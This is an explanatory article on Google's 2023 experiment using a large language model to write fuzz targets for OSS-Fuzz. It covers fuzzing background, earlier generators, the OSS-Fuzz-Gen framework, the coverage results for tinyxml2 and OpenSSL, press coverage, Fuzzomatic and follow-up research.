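# Google's August 2023 post "AI-Powered Fuzzing: Breaking the Bug Hunting Barrier"

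## What problem was the post trying to solve?

Dongge Liu, Jonathan Metzman and Oliver Chang published "AI-Powered Fuzzing: Breaking the Bug Hunting Barrier" on Google's security blog on 16 August 2023. Its central claim is that a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained to predict text, can write the small programs that connect an automated bug-finding tool to the code under test, so that more of that code can be tested without anyone writing more of these programs by hand. The best example was tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML files, where the share of source lines that ran during testing rose from 38% to 69%.

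Fuzzing finds bugs by running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes and other faults. All three authors worked on it. Chang started and leads both OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, and OSV.dev, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. Metzman wrote fuzzers and the infrastructure that runs them, according to *Jonathan Metzman* (2019), his speaker page for the security conference Black Hat. Liu had just co-written, with Chang and four academics, a study of why fuzzers stop making progress.

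### How fuzzing works

Most programs reject malformed input within a few lines of code, so a fuzzer that only feeds them random bytes wastes most of its runs. Coverage-guided fuzzers, the kind that OSS-Fuzz runs, do better by tracking which code each input reaches. *Beyond the Coverage Plateau* (2023), a study by Gao, Pham and colleagues including Liu and Chang, describes the usual loop. The fuzzer picks an input from a stock of samples, such as a handful of small image files, and mutates it, for instance by flipping a bit or deleting some bytes. It then runs the program on the mutated input, while instructions added by the compiler record which code runs. If the input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the stock to mutate further in later rounds. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input so that a developer can reproduce the crash.

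A toy example in LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual of a widely used fuzzing engine, shows why the feedback matters. The program under test crashes only if its input begins with "HI!". Random guessing would produce those three bytes about once in 16.8 million tries. But the program checks the characters one at a time, so an input that begins with "H" runs one more line of code than one that doesn't, and the fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. In the manual's sample run, the fuzzer saved the first input that ran new code on try 144 and the fourth on try 1,696, before it found the crash.

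A fuzzer that relied on ordinary crashes alone would miss many bugs. In C and C++ the programmer manages memory by hand, and a program that reads a few bytes past the end of a buffer will often keep running. Developers therefore compile the code with sanitizers, checks that stop the program when it makes this kind of error, so that the fuzzer can record a crash. *FUDGE* (Babić, Bucur and colleagues, 2019) lists buffer overflows and the use of memory after the program has released it among the bugs that sanitizers are meant to catch, and describes such bugs as often exploitable.

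### Why a library needs a fuzz target

A standalone program has a front door: the fuzzer can start it and hand it a file. A library has none. It is a collection of functions for other programs to call, and somebody has to write the code that calls them. That code is the fuzz target, a short function that takes an array of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to the library. (Some of the literature says "fuzz driver" or "harness" for the same thing.)

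The function may be hard to get right even if it is only ten lines long. According to *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it must turn raw bytes into arguments of the right types, call the library's functions in a sensible order, handle errors, and free the memory it allocates. It must also survive empty, enormous and malformed inputs, and behave the same way each time it receives the same bytes so that people can reproduce crashes.

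Most of the difficulty is in getting the order of calls right. *FuzzGen*, a 2020 paper by Ispoglou, Austin and colleagues, gives the example of libmpeg2, a video library. Before decoding a frame, the caller has to ask how many memory records the library needs, allocate them, fill them in and initialise a decoder object. Little of this is formally specified. If a fuzz target skips a step, the library may write to unallocated memory and crash. This false crash looks like a vulnerability, and a developer has to spend time finding out that the only mistake is in the target.

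A target can also fail in a less noticeable way, by calling too few of the library's functions. Nothing crashes, but large parts of the library never run, whatever bytes the fuzzer produces. Line coverage, the share of source lines that run at least once during fuzzing, is the usual measure of this.

### OSS-Fuzz and the code it did not reach

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in beta on 1 December 2016 with the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a Linux Foundation project that funded critical open-source software (Google, *Announcing OSS-Fuzz*, 2016). Maintainers connect their project once and supply fuzz targets, and Google provides the machines and reports the bugs. Five months after the launch, Chang, Arya and colleagues reported in *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) that the service had 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. By the time of the 2023 post, it covered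 over 1,000 projects, and the team had found over 10,000 vulnerabilities and verified their fixes. The latest totals on the project's page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, are over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs as of May 2025.

Liu, Metzman and Chang report that, despite this record, fuzzing reached only around 30% of a project's code on average. A fuzzer cannot find a fault in code it never runs, so most of the code in the enrolled projects was not benefiting from the service.

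The post cites "recent research" for its claim that the most effective remedy is to add fuzz targets, rather than run the fuzzers for longer. *Beyond the Coverage Plateau*, by Gao and colleagues, appeared a month before the post and fits that description. It starts from the observation that fuzzers stall. In a 2023 competition, most entrants stopped gaining coverage on LibPNG, the standard library for PNG images, within 14 hours. To find out why, the researchers used Fuzz Introspector, the OSS-Fuzz tool that shows which parts of a project fuzzing does not reach, to examine 34 places in LibPNG and the graph-analysis library iGraph where progress stopped. At 21 of the 34 (reported as 61.7%), the obstacle had nothing to do with the input.

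LibPNG, for example, had a single fuzz target, which never called the function that tells the library how to treat unfamiliar sections of an image file. The code for handling those sections had therefore not run in more than six years of fuzzing, and no PNG file would have made it run. When the researchers wrote a new target that used a simpler part of LibPNG's interface, the fuzzer reached that code.

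This is good evidence that missing fuzz targets hold fuzzing back, but weaker evidence that adding them is the *most* effective remedy. The study was preliminary and covered only two libraries. Two of the 21 obstacles guard placeholder code that the researchers thought would never run, which leaves 19 of 34, or 56%, that a new or altered target might remove. The libraries had also been fuzzed for years, so mutation had presumably already overcome most of the obstacles it could. That last limitation hardly matters for OSS-Fuzz, since many of its projects have also been fuzzed for years.

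A later case from outside Google supports the same argument. GStreamer, a multimedia framework that many Linux desktops use to open video and audio files, had been on OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. The researcher's article, *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, reports that GStreamer had two active fuzz targets and coverage of around 19%, while OpenSSL, the encryption library, had 139 targets. The article also warns against treating coverage as the goal, because a fuzzer must reach a line to find a bug there, but reaching it is often not enough. In one example, a fuzzer ran a function 1,910 times without triggering its division-by-zero bug, which occurs only when one field has a particular value.

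### Who writes the targets

Writing fuzz targets was one of the few steps in fuzzing a project that nobody had automated. Liu, Metzman and Chang compared it to writing unit tests, since it is manual, project-specific work done by maintainers who are often volunteers. They thought the security benefit justified a maintainer's initial effort, but that a comprehensive set of targets was too much to expect. They estimated that matching the tinyxml2 result by hand would take at least a day's work, and that doing the same for every OSS-Fuzz project would take several years.

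*How Effective Are They?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that hundreds of contributors wrote OSS-Fuzz's thousands of existing targets over seven years. Targets also need maintenance after they are written, because the libraries they test keep changing. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) examines how targets degrade across 29,019 versions from 433 OSS-Fuzz projects, and treats this as a problem that fuzzing researchers had overlooked. An estimate of several years for one round of writing targets therefore, if anything, understates the work.

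### Heartbleed as the motivating case

"AI-Powered Fuzzing" cites Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014, to show what is at stake when code isn't fuzzed. The protocol that secures web traffic lets a computer check that a connection is alive by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender also states the message's length, and OpenSSL didn't check that figure against the actual length. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive the difference from the server's memory, which might hold passwords or the server's private keys. The flaw had been in released versions for two years, and around half a million secure web servers were thought to be vulnerable.

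The post says fuzzing could have found bugs of this sort "easily", and there is some support for this. A year after the disclosure, Hanno Böck reported in *How Heartbleed could've been found* (2015) that he had rediscovered the bug with what he called a reasonably simple setup, which combined the fuzzer american fuzzy lop with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors. The sanitizer was essential because an over-read like Heartbleed leaks data without causing a crash. The run took only six hours (Wheeler, 2015). The libFuzzer manual points readers to a tutorial on detecting Heartbleed in one second.

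Those times leave out the human work of setting up the fuzzer. Michal Zalewski (2015), who wrote american fuzzy lop, asked on a security mailing list why nobody had done this earlier, and whether the setup had been too counterintuitive or there had been other barriers to entry. Arnold (2015) replied, in *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!*, that Böck had got network traffic into the fuzzer by storing the packets as files. Arnold thought this was clever, but that it took some effort and would not work far beyond the opening exchanges of a few protocols. So Heartbleed was easy to find once somebody had connected the fuzzer to the right code. Liu, Metzman and Chang wanted to automate that connecting work, which makes Heartbleed a better example for the post than the word "easily" suggests.

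### Generating targets before language models

Google had already tried to automate the writing of fuzz targets with FUDGE, a 2019 system by Babić and colleagues. It was based on the idea that programs that already use a library show how to call it properly. FUDGE scanned Google's entire codebase for functions that call a given library and appear to pass it a buffer of bytes. From each function it extracted the library calls and the statements they depend on, leaving blanks where a value had come from the surrounding application. It then filled the blanks in several ways, sometimes with a constant and sometimes with bytes from the fuzzer. It built and briefly ran every variant, discarded those that crashed at once, and left the rest for developers to review.

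In one example, FUDGE took a function from the 3D graphics engine Ogre that decodes pictures with the FreeImage library, and reduced it to a compact fuzz target for FreeImage. A person then needed a few minutes to fix a memory leak and tidy the code. In all, FUDGE produced thousands of candidate targets. Developers adopted over 200 of them, and running these led to over 150 bug fixes.

FuzzGen, by Ispoglou and colleagues, removed the need for a human reviewer. FUDGE extracted each target from a single piece of code that called the library. FuzzGen instead combined all the programs on a system that used the library into one graph, which recorded the order and arguments of the library calls, and generated longer targets from it. On seven libraries, these targets averaged 54.94% coverage, compared with 48.00% for targets that experts wrote by hand, and exposed 17 previously unpatched vulnerabilities.

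Despite these results from program analysis, people were still writing OSS-Fuzz's targets by hand in 2023. Part of the reason is that Google had not released FUDGE, and FuzzGen supported only certain kinds of library. A more basic limitation is that both systems learn from existing code that calls the library. Gao and colleagues could find no code in LibPNG's own codebase that called the interface used by the new target described above, so they judged that FUDGE might well be unable to produce that target. Code that nobody has fuzzed may well have few callers. Researchers have since worked on removing the dependence on calling code without using language models. *Liberating Libraries through Automated Fuzz Driver Generation* (Toffalini, Badoux and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not need any, but reports a true positive ratio of only 25%, which it describes as double the previous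 best.

A language model offered a different source of knowledge about how to call a library. It has already been trained on a great deal of code, and the prompt can supply whatever else it needs as plain text. Zhang and colleagues list documentation, error messages and example code snippets as material a model can use directly, whereas older generators had to run a program analysis on their examples. The researchers expected the approach to transfer more easily between projects and to produce more readable code, which matters if a maintainer is to adopt it.

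FUDGE copied its sequences of calls from software that people were using, which gave some assurance that the sequences were valid. A model's output lacks that assurance. It may look right, and even compile, while calling the library in a way that its developers never allowed. Liu, Metzman and Chang built a system to test whether a model could write additional fuzz targets for maintainers. In the post, they did not compare their approach with FUDGE or the other earlier tools.

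## How did the language model write the fuzz targets?

Liu, Metzman and Chang built a program, which they called an evaluation framework, to connect OSS-Fuzz to the language model. It takes a piece of under-tested code, requests a fuzz target from the model, compiles and runs it, and records whether any new code ran. Google's post describes this only briefly, in five steps. More detail became available in January 2024, when Google released the framework as open source under the name OSS-Fuzz-Gen. That version included another five months of work, so its documentation is a good but inexact guide to the 2023 experiment.

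### Choosing the code

First, Fuzz Introspector finds code in the project that existing targets barely test and that looks worth testing, and passes it to the framework. The post calls such code "high-potential" but does not define the term. Fuzz Introspector's *OSS-Fuzz guides* show one way to look for it, which is to list every function in a project that has no coverage and rank the list by complexity. A function with many branches and loops has more places where a bug could occur than one that returns a stored value.

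OSS-Fuzz-Gen has several rules for selecting functions to fuzz. A table of bugs in Google's *oss-fuzz-gen* repository lists the rule that led to each discovery. One common entry is "Far reach, low coverage", which presumably means functions that lead to a lot of other code, little of which has run. Another includes "easy params", which suggests a preference for functions whose arguments are easy to build from raw bytes.

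According to the *Usage guide* for OSS-Fuzz-Gen, a short configuration file specifies the function to test, and the model then has to write a target for that function. This is a narrower job than the post's heading, "Hey LLM, fuzz this project for me", suggests.

### What went into the prompt

In the second step, the framework builds the prompt. The post mentions only that the prompt includes project-specific information. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), a progress report on the same work, describes the 2023 prompt as a simple one that included compilation errors and hardcoded examples. "Hardcoded" presumably means that people picked the examples in advance and the framework did not search for ones that suited each function.

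The default prompt in OSS-Fuzz-Gen has four parts. The first gives the goal and important instructions. The second gives notes for the particular model, such as common mistakes to avoid. The third gives examples, each of which pairs a function's signature (its name, argument types and result type) with the fuzz target that a person wrote for it. These examples may come from the same project or from others. The last part gives the new function's signature in the same format, so the model only has to continue the pattern. The prompt can also include the new function's source code, examples of its use and the definitions of its argument types.

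A later prompt, which Google published in 2024, requires that the answer compile and call the function under test. The second requirement is needed because a model can write a target that compiles and runs without calling that function.

Google reports that the code from the early prompts would not compile, and that coverage improved only after several rounds of rewriting the prompts and testing the results. The claim that coverage of tinyxml2 improved without any intervention from the team therefore needs qualifying. Nobody edited the targets for tinyxml2, but people had already worked on the prompts. That work can at least be reused, since a prompt template that suits one C++ library will often suit the next.

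### Running the target and repairing it

The model, which the post identifies only as one of Google's own, returns a fuzz target. In the third step, the framework runs the target, and in the fourth, it checks for a change in code coverage. OSS-Fuzz-Gen does this by running the target under libFuzzer for a set time and comparing its line coverage with that of the human-written targets OSS-Fuzz already runs. The example command for tinyxml2 in the *Usage guide* fuzzes for 30 seconds, which is enough to see whether a target reaches new code but hardly enough to find a subtle bug in that code.

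In the fifth step, the framework tries to fix targets that fail to compile. The post lists this step last, although a target must compile before it can run. The framework sends the compiler's error messages to the model, asks for a corrected version, and compiles the code from the reply. OSS-Fuzz-Gen makes up to five such attempts per target.

Google gives an example of errors that a model fixed in a fuzz target for httplib, a C++ library for web servers and clients. The model had used a type, MultiPartFile, that does not exist in the library, and had marked a function as overriding one that C++ does not let it override. Mistakes like these suit a repair loop because the compiler reports the exact line and the name it could not find.

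A compiler checks only that the code is valid C or C++. If a function expects the name of a file, the model might write a target that passes the fuzzer's bytes as the name instead of first writing them into a file. That target would compile, but when run it would keep trying and failing to open files with nonsensical names.

### A worked example with tinyxml2

The copy of tinyxml2 in Android's source code comes with a human-written fuzz target that only passes the fuzzer's bytes to the parser, which turns XML text into a tree of objects in memory. The illustrative target below, which is not output from Google's experiment, does the same and then prints the document.

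```cpp
// Illustration: parse the fuzzer's bytes, then print the document.
#include <cstddef>
#include <cstdint>
#include <string>
#include "tinyxml2.h"

extern "C" int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  std::string text(reinterpret_cast<const char *>(data), size);

  tinyxml2::XMLDocument doc;
  if (doc.Parse(text.c_str()) != tinyxml2::XML_SUCCESS) {
    return 0;  // Not well-formed XML, so there is nothing to print.
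  }

  tinyxml2::XMLPrinter printer;
  doc.Print(&printer);  // The added call.
  return 0;
}
```

The first line of the function's body copies the fuzzer's bytes into a string. When `Parse` receives only a pointer, it finds the end of the text by looking for a zero byte, which the fuzzer's array may not contain. Without the copy, the library could read past the end of the array, causing a false crash.

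`Parse` then runs the code that recognises tags, attributes, comments and text. The human-written target stops there. The call to `Print` adds the code that walks through the tree, writes tags, attributes and comments, and replaces characters such as "&" and "<" with their escaped forms. The fuzzer has already found strange documents that get past the parser, and this code now runs on them too.

The example also shows that a target needs little code to raise coverage. This one would detect a memory error caused by printing, but not a mistake in the printed text. A more thorough target would parse the printed text again and stop if the second document differed from the first.

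### Reading the framework's output

Google's *oss-fuzz-gen* repository lists four measures for judging generated targets: whether they compile, whether they crash, how much code they cover, and how much of that code the human-written targets do not cover. The *Usage guide* shows a sample result for `XMLDocument::Print`, the function in the example above.

| Figure | Sample value | What it measures |
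|---|---|---|
| Build success rate | 1.0 | Share of the generated targets that compile |
| Crash rate | 0.125 | Share that crash when the framework runs them |
| Maximum coverage | 0.291 | Highest line coverage that any one target reached |
| Maximum line coverage difference | 0.113 | Largest share of lines that any one target reached and the human-written targets did not |

All the targets in this batch compiled. The best one is in a folder named "fixed_targets", so the build rate probably describes the batch after the repair loop had run, and is weak evidence of how often the model was right on the first attempt.

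Ordinary fuzzing aims to cause crashes, but here Google treats an immediate crash as a likely mistake in the fuzz target. That is reasonable for a library that OSS-Fuzz has tested for years. The crash rate of 0.125, or one in eight, doesn't separate false crashes from real bugs.

Both coverage figures come from target 08 in the batch. It ran about 29% of the lines. About 11 percentage points of that coverage were new, and existing targets already covered the other 18 or so. Much of the overlap is probably the parser, which any target has to go through before it has a document to print. Both figures are the highest in the batch, so they don't represent a typical target.

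The percentages also have an unusual denominator, which is only the code linked into the fuzz target and may be less than the whole project. Parts of a large library that the target leaves out therefore do not lower its score. This makes little difference for tinyxml2, since nearly the whole library is in one source file. The sample is also not comparable with the 31-point rise for tinyxml2 in the 2023 post, because that rise combined five targets, each for a different part of the code.

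### How much the prompt mattered

The 2023 post does not compare prompts, so readers can't tell how much the examples or the repair loop contributed. Zhang and colleagues measured both. They first posted their study in July 2023, a month before Google's post, and revised it after the release of OSS-Fuzz-Gen. They had five models write fuzz targets for each of 86 functions from 30 C projects on OSS-Fuzz, using six prompting strategies and five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They evaluated 736,430 targets and spent over $8,000 on model fees.

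To count as a success, a target had to compile and gain coverage during one minute of fuzzing, with no crashes except those caused by known, real bugs in the library. It then had to pass tests that the researchers had written by hand for the particular function, which checked, for instance, that the target called it.

The table shows how many of the 86 tasks GPT-4 and text-bison-001 each solved at whichever temperature worked best. GPT-4 was the strongest model in the study, and text-bison-001 was the one from Google.

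| What the model received | Attempts per task | GPT-4 | text-bison-001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function name | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Function name | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| Header file and declaration | 40 | 41 | 15 |
| The same, with documentation | 40 | 41 | 14 |
| The same, with example code | 40 | 63 | 38 |
| Header file and declaration, with repair | 40 | 62 | 20 |
| Any of the above information, with repair | 40 | 78 | 42 |

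With GPT-4, the share of tasks solved rose from 10% to 91%. Repetition alone explains much of this increase. Documentation made almost no difference, partly because 37 of the functions had none, and partly because the existing documentation tended to summarise a function's purpose and leave out details a caller needs.

Example code helped far more. To fuzz one function in the graph library iGraph, for instance, a working target must first replace the library's error handler, because iGraph by default aborts the whole program on malformed input, which is constant in fuzzing. Almost nothing in the function's declaration indicates this, but some of iGraph's own tests replace the handler, and a model given one of those tests can copy the step. In the study, tests and examples from the project itself were the best source of such code.

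Zhang and colleagues found their examples by searching public code for functions that call the function under test, and deliberately left out existing fuzz targets. The examples in OSS-Fuzz-Gen's default prompt are instead human-written fuzz targets for other functions. They show a model what a good target looks like, but may contain nothing about the quirks of the function it has to call. If the 2023 prompt worked the same way, it probably did best on functions with conventional interfaces, which tinyxml2 has many of.

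Repair helped because error messages, like examples, contain information the first prompt lacked. One function in the study needed a callback, a function that the caller supplies for the library to call. Without repair, the models passed either nothing or the name of a function that did not exist. The resulting error identified the missing function, which the model could then write.

### Why 91% solved does not mean 91% correct

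Zhang and colleagues counted a task as solved if the model produced at least one effective target for it. In the best configuration, the model had 40 independent attempts at each function, with up to five rounds of repair in each attempt. GPT-4 solved 78 of the 86 tasks in this configuration. It needed more than one attempt for 37 of them, so it solved 41, or 48% of the total, on the first attempt. Averaged over all configurations, 45% of the solved tasks took more than ten queries for each effective target. The benefit of repetition fell quickly, and the researchers recommend no more than six rounds.

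A program often can't pick out the good targets, which makes a low success rate per attempt harder for a service like OSS-Fuzz to tolerate. For 29 of the 86 functions, the researchers had to write tests beyond the basic check that the target called the function, for example to confirm that the fuzzer's bytes went into a file's contents and not its name. They warn that without their hand-written checks and their filter for known bugs, false positives would have swamped the fuzzing results. Every configuration failed on five functions because they needed elaborate preparation. One, from the terminal program tmux, required a session, a window and a pane in the right relationship to one another.

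On 53 tasks, the generated targets that passed filtering mostly matched or beat the targets on OSS-Fuzz in coverage and in the number of distinct crashes over 24 hours of fuzzing. But they tended to make only the calls they needed, and none checked whether the library's output was correct, as the second parse in the tinyxml2 example would. The human-written targets for 15 of the 78 solved tasks included at least one such check.

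The study also led to changes in Google's framework. Zhang and colleagues found that OSS-Fuzz-Gen's code already repeated each request ten times and used a low temperature, both in line with their results. But it repaired only build errors. Once a target compiled, generation stopped, and people had to check by hand whether it was valid. In the researchers' analysis of 52,824 failed targets, compilers reported only four of the nine kinds of mistake. The other five, such as forgetting to initialise an argument or failing to free memory, appeared when the target ran.

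They therefore added code to OSS-Fuzz-Gen that detects errors during a short run, sorts them by type and sends them back to the model for repair. This code became part of the main version, which then supported 282 projects. The main version did not include their hand-written tests because each applied to a particular function. A target that misused a library without crashing or stalling could therefore still pass.

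## What did the 2023 experiment show, and how was it received?

### The coverage gains

Google saw projects gain between 1.5% and 31% in code coverage. The top figure must come from tinyxml2, the library Google chose as its example, where coverage rose from 38% to 69%. That is a gain of 31 percentage points, or about 82% in relative terms, so the example shows Google's best result rather than a typical one.

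The gain was still large. The existing fuzz targets missed 62% of tinyxml2's lines, and the five generated targets reached half of those lines.

Google's post gives no average and does not list the other projects' gains. It also leaves out a less flattering figure. The generated targets compiled for only 14 of the 31 projects in the experiment (45%), according to *Introducing Fuzzomatic* (Amiet, 2023), which attributes the figure to Google's research. Amiet works for Kudelski Security, which built its own tool after reading about Google's.

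A project without a working target cannot gain coverage. If both figures cover the same set of projects, 17 of the 31 gained nothing, and the range of 1.5 to 31 points applies to at most the other 14. The median gain would then be zero, and the mean across all 31 projects would be at most about 13 points and possibly below 2.

Google's next published run suggests that this failure rate was not due to the small sample. On 31 January 2024, Google tested its framework on 297 projects and obtained targets that added coverage for 160 of them (54%), with a largest gain of 29%. Adding coverage is a stricter test than compiling, so the system had probably improved, but it still failed on nearly half of the projects.

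### The labour estimate

Google's estimate of several years' manual work is arithmetically sound. At one day per project, 1,000 projects would take one person 1,000 working days, or about four years.

The estimate assumes other projects are as small and simple as tinyxml2, but many aren't. The main function of tinyxml2 takes a string of text, which is close to what a fuzzer supplies. A video decoder that needs several setup steps would take longer, and so would a library as large as OpenSSL. Four years is therefore best read as a lower bound on the manual work.

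The estimate of four person-years is a poor measure of how much work the model saved. Google did not count the hours its team spent on the prompts, and a system that produced working targets for 45% of projects would have left people to write targets for the rest, which were probably harder. Four person-years is also not much for a company of Google's size. The better argument for automation is that someone has to learn each project's code before writing targets for it, and has to revisit them when the code changes.

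### Rediscovering a flaw in OpenSSL

In Google's other notable result, a generated target for OpenSSL rediscovered a flaw listed as CVE-2022-3602 in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. OpenSSL (2022) had disclosed the flaw on 1 November 2022. It was in the code that verifies certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. Names in a certificate may contain punycode, which represents non-English characters using plain letters and digits, and OpenSSL 3.0.0 had introduced a decoder for it. *Fix CVE-2022-3602 in punycode decoder* (Pauli, 2022) describes an off-by-one error that let the decoder write one number past the end of its buffer.

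That number took up four bytes, which an attacker could control by putting a crafted email address in a certificate. This would probably crash the program, but it could also let the attacker run their own code. OpenSSL first rated the flaw critical, then lowered the rating to high, partly because on some Linux distributions the four bytes landed in memory that the program had not yet used, according to OpenSSL's *CVE-2022-3786 and CVE-2022-3602* (2022). The attack required either a certificate authority to sign the malicious certificate or an application to continue after failing to trace the certificate to a trusted issuer.

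OSS-Fuzz missed the flaw even though OpenSSL already had a fuzz target for certificates. *Why CVE-2022-3602 was not detected by fuzz testing* (2022), a blog post published two days after the disclosure, traces the calls that lead to the decoder. The existing target read certificates but never verified them, and OpenSSL decodes punycode only during verification. Metzman, who later co-wrote Google's post, pointed the blogger to a coverage report in which other targets did begin verification. But those targets supplied no valid chain of certificates, so OpenSSL stopped before it checked any names. The blogger borrowed code from OpenSSL's tests and got through most of the verification, but did not reach the decoder. Reaching it this way would have taken a lot of work and some familiarity with OpenSSL.

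The day after the disclosure, Böck (2022), who had earlier rediscovered Heartbleed by fuzzing, posted a target that takes a much shorter route, skipping certificates and passing the fuzzer's bytes straight to the decoder. The function's body is four lines long, and Böck reported that it crashed "almost instantly". The security company Rapid7 judged that the flaw "could have been trivially discovered with any amount of fuzzing or testing".

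The case therefore supports Google's argument that bugs go undetected in code that lacks fuzz targets. It is weaker evidence of the model's ability, because a very simple target was enough to find the bug.

Google does not say how its framework came to work on this function. It would be impressive if Fuzz Introspector had picked the decoder out of all the under-tested code in OpenSSL. But Metzman had publicly discussed this flaw nine months earlier, so somebody may have pointed the framework at the decoder to see whether it would find the bug, which would be a legitimate but easier test.

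It is also unclear whether the model's training data included the answer. The fix, tests for the flaw and Böck's fuzz target had all been public since November 2022. Ten days after the fix, Pauli added a fuzz target for the decoder to OpenSSL. Google did not say when the model's training data ended. Training on this material would have helped the model, though perhaps not much, because the fuzzer searches for the bug and the model only had to write a correct call to a function with four arguments.

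Google's statement that this area of code "previously did not have fuzzing coverage" was true of the vulnerable versions of OpenSSL. Google must have used one of those versions, or put the bug back, since the fuzzer could not otherwise have triggered it. By August 2023, however, OpenSSL's current code included Pauli's human-written target for the same function.

Testing on a known bug also makes the result easier to interpret than it would be in practice, because Google's team could compare the crash with a published description. A new crash might be false. This is especially hard to tell when the target calls an internal function directly, as Böck's does, because the rest of the library may never pass that function the input that crashed it. A single rediscovery does not show how often generated targets would find unknown bugs, or how many false crashes developers would have to sort through.

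### What the post left out

Google linked to example prompts and an experiment report for more detail. The post itself doesn't give the experiment's cost, how many attempts a working target took, how long the fuzzers ran, how the team chose its sample of projects, or how many crashes were false. It also doesn't report any previously unknown bugs (new vulnerabilities followed from 2024 on).

The number of attempts largely determines the cost, and Zhang and colleagues found that models often needed many. A reader of Google's post can't tell whether the five tinyxml2 targets took five requests or hundreds.

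### The press

The trade publication SecurityWeek covered the experiment on 21 August 2023 in *Google Brings AI Magic to Fuzz Testing With Eye-Opening Results*. It wrote that the results suggested language models "will radically alter the bug-hunting space". The article mostly quotes Google and includes no outside comment. Google had written that tinyxml2's coverage rose without interventions "from our team", but SecurityWeek strengthened this to "from humans".

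A later SecurityWeek report on the framework's open-source release made a larger error, describing a 30% increase in code coverage on more than 300 projects. Google reported at the time that the largest increase for any project was 29%, so 30% can't have been the general result.

SiliconANGLE's *Google’s new use of generative AI could boost ‘fuzzing’* (2023) was more cautious and did seek an outside view. Dudu Mimran, chief technology officer of a Deutsche Telekom laboratory at Ben Gurion University, said progress in using language models to find and fix bugs was promising, but warned that the same models were helping attackers. However, the article misread Google's average coverage figure of about 30% to mean that OSS-Fuzz can analyse only a third of a project's code, when the figure reflects the targets people had written so far.

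SiliconANGLE also raised the possibility that attackers would use the same technique, though it saw the expense of training language models as some protection. That expense was little protection, since attackers could have an existing model write fuzz targets. The article also included a more practical worry from Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, who had complained a week earlier that someone was flooding open-source projects with automated bug reports. Lorenc was not writing about Google's work, but a system that produced many false crashes could burden the same maintainers in the same way.

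### Fuzzomatic

Kudelski Security responded to Google's experiment by building Fuzzomatic, which Amiet introduced in December 2023. The tool is for projects that have no working fuzz target, whereas all the projects in Google's experiment already had at least one, which Google could use as an example in its prompts. Fuzzomatic handles only Rust code. Nearly all Rust projects share one build system and a similar layout, which makes them much easier to process automatically than C or C++ projects.

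Fuzzomatic tries several sources in turn until one yields a useful target. It can give the model the project's README, example programs, unit tests or benchmarks. Alternatively, it uses the Rust compiler's documentation tool to list public functions, then scores them by name and argument types. A function scores well if its name contains "parse" or if it takes only an array of bytes. Fuzzomatic fills in a fixed template for each of the eight best functions and uses the model only if the result fails to compile.

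Amiet ran the tool on the 50 most popular Rust projects on GitHub that matched the search "parser library". Thirteen dropped out because they already had some fuzzing, did not use the standard build system or did not build at all. The results for the remaining 37 were:

| Result | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one target compiled | 35 | 95% |
| At least one target was useful | 34 | 92% |
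| At least one bug found | 14 | 38% |

"Useful" here means that coverage changed significantly during a run of at most ten seconds. The experiment took less than 12 hours and cost $2.90 in OpenAI fees, mostly for GPT-3.5, which was not the strongest model available. Amiet noted that attackers could also use the tool, and the price would not deter them.

These numbers are hardly comparable with Google's 14 of 31, though they look far better, because parsers are close to ideal for fuzzing (they are built to accept arbitrary text) and Amiet had excluded projects that did not build. The model also deserves less credit than the headline suggests. The template method, in which simple rules generate the code and the model only repairs it, produced 62% of the useful targets and 77% of those that found a bug.

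The bugs were also mostly minor. They included array indexing errors, integer overflows and deliberate checks that stop the program, and most only made the software crash. Crashes are much less serious than the memory corruption in OpenSSL, though Amiet pointed out that Rust does not check for integer overflow by default in release builds, so the program may continue with a wrong value.

Amiet presented Fuzzomatic as a way to find "low-hanging fruit", not as a replacement for manual fuzzing. He wrote that a person with deep knowledge of the code will still write a more effective target. But when the tool finds a bug, it usually does so much faster than a person could learn the code and write a target. Even a target that fails to compile may give a developer a useful draft. Google (2024) later mentioned generating Rust fuzz targets as an example of work its approach had inspired.

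### Criticism from researchers

The most specific criticism from the time came from researchers with a competing system. Lyu, Xie and colleagues (2023) discuss Google's work among other early attempts in *Prompt Fuzzing for Fuzz Driver Generation*, first posted in December 2023. They object that these systems checked the model's output only with compilers or simple rules, and so let through misuses of the library that cause many false crashes. They also object that the generated targets used too narrow a range of library calls, and so missed rarely used code and the complicated situations in which bugs tend to occur.

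The first objection applies to the repair process Google described in 2023, which dealt only with compilation errors. The problem it raises is also hard to solve. Lyu and colleagues test each generated program by fuzzing it and reject any that triggers a memory error or similar fault, even though this occasionally discards one that has found a real bug. Even after this filtering, only 33 of the 49 crashes their system reported were genuine new bugs. The second objection is harder to apply to tinyxml2, where five targets covered different parts of the library. Google published too little about the other projects to judge whether it applies to them.

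In 2024, the security researcher Ben Hawkes doubted that language models could find security bugs in real software by reading it, but supported using them to write fuzz targets. In Isosceles' *Robots Dream of Root Shells*, Hawkes wrote that Google seemed to have had "some good success" with generated targets, and recommended that entrants in a US government competition for automated bug-finding also use a model to write targets and a conventional fuzzer to search for bugs.

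## Did later work bear out the post's claims?

### More coverage and more bugs

Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023) predicted that extra coverage would reveal vulnerabilities that fuzzing had missed. Google reported evidence for this in January 2024. Generated fuzz targets had exposed two new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for years, one in cJSON, a parser for the JSON data format, and one in libplist, a library for Apple's property-list files. In each case, the library could read memory outside a buffer.

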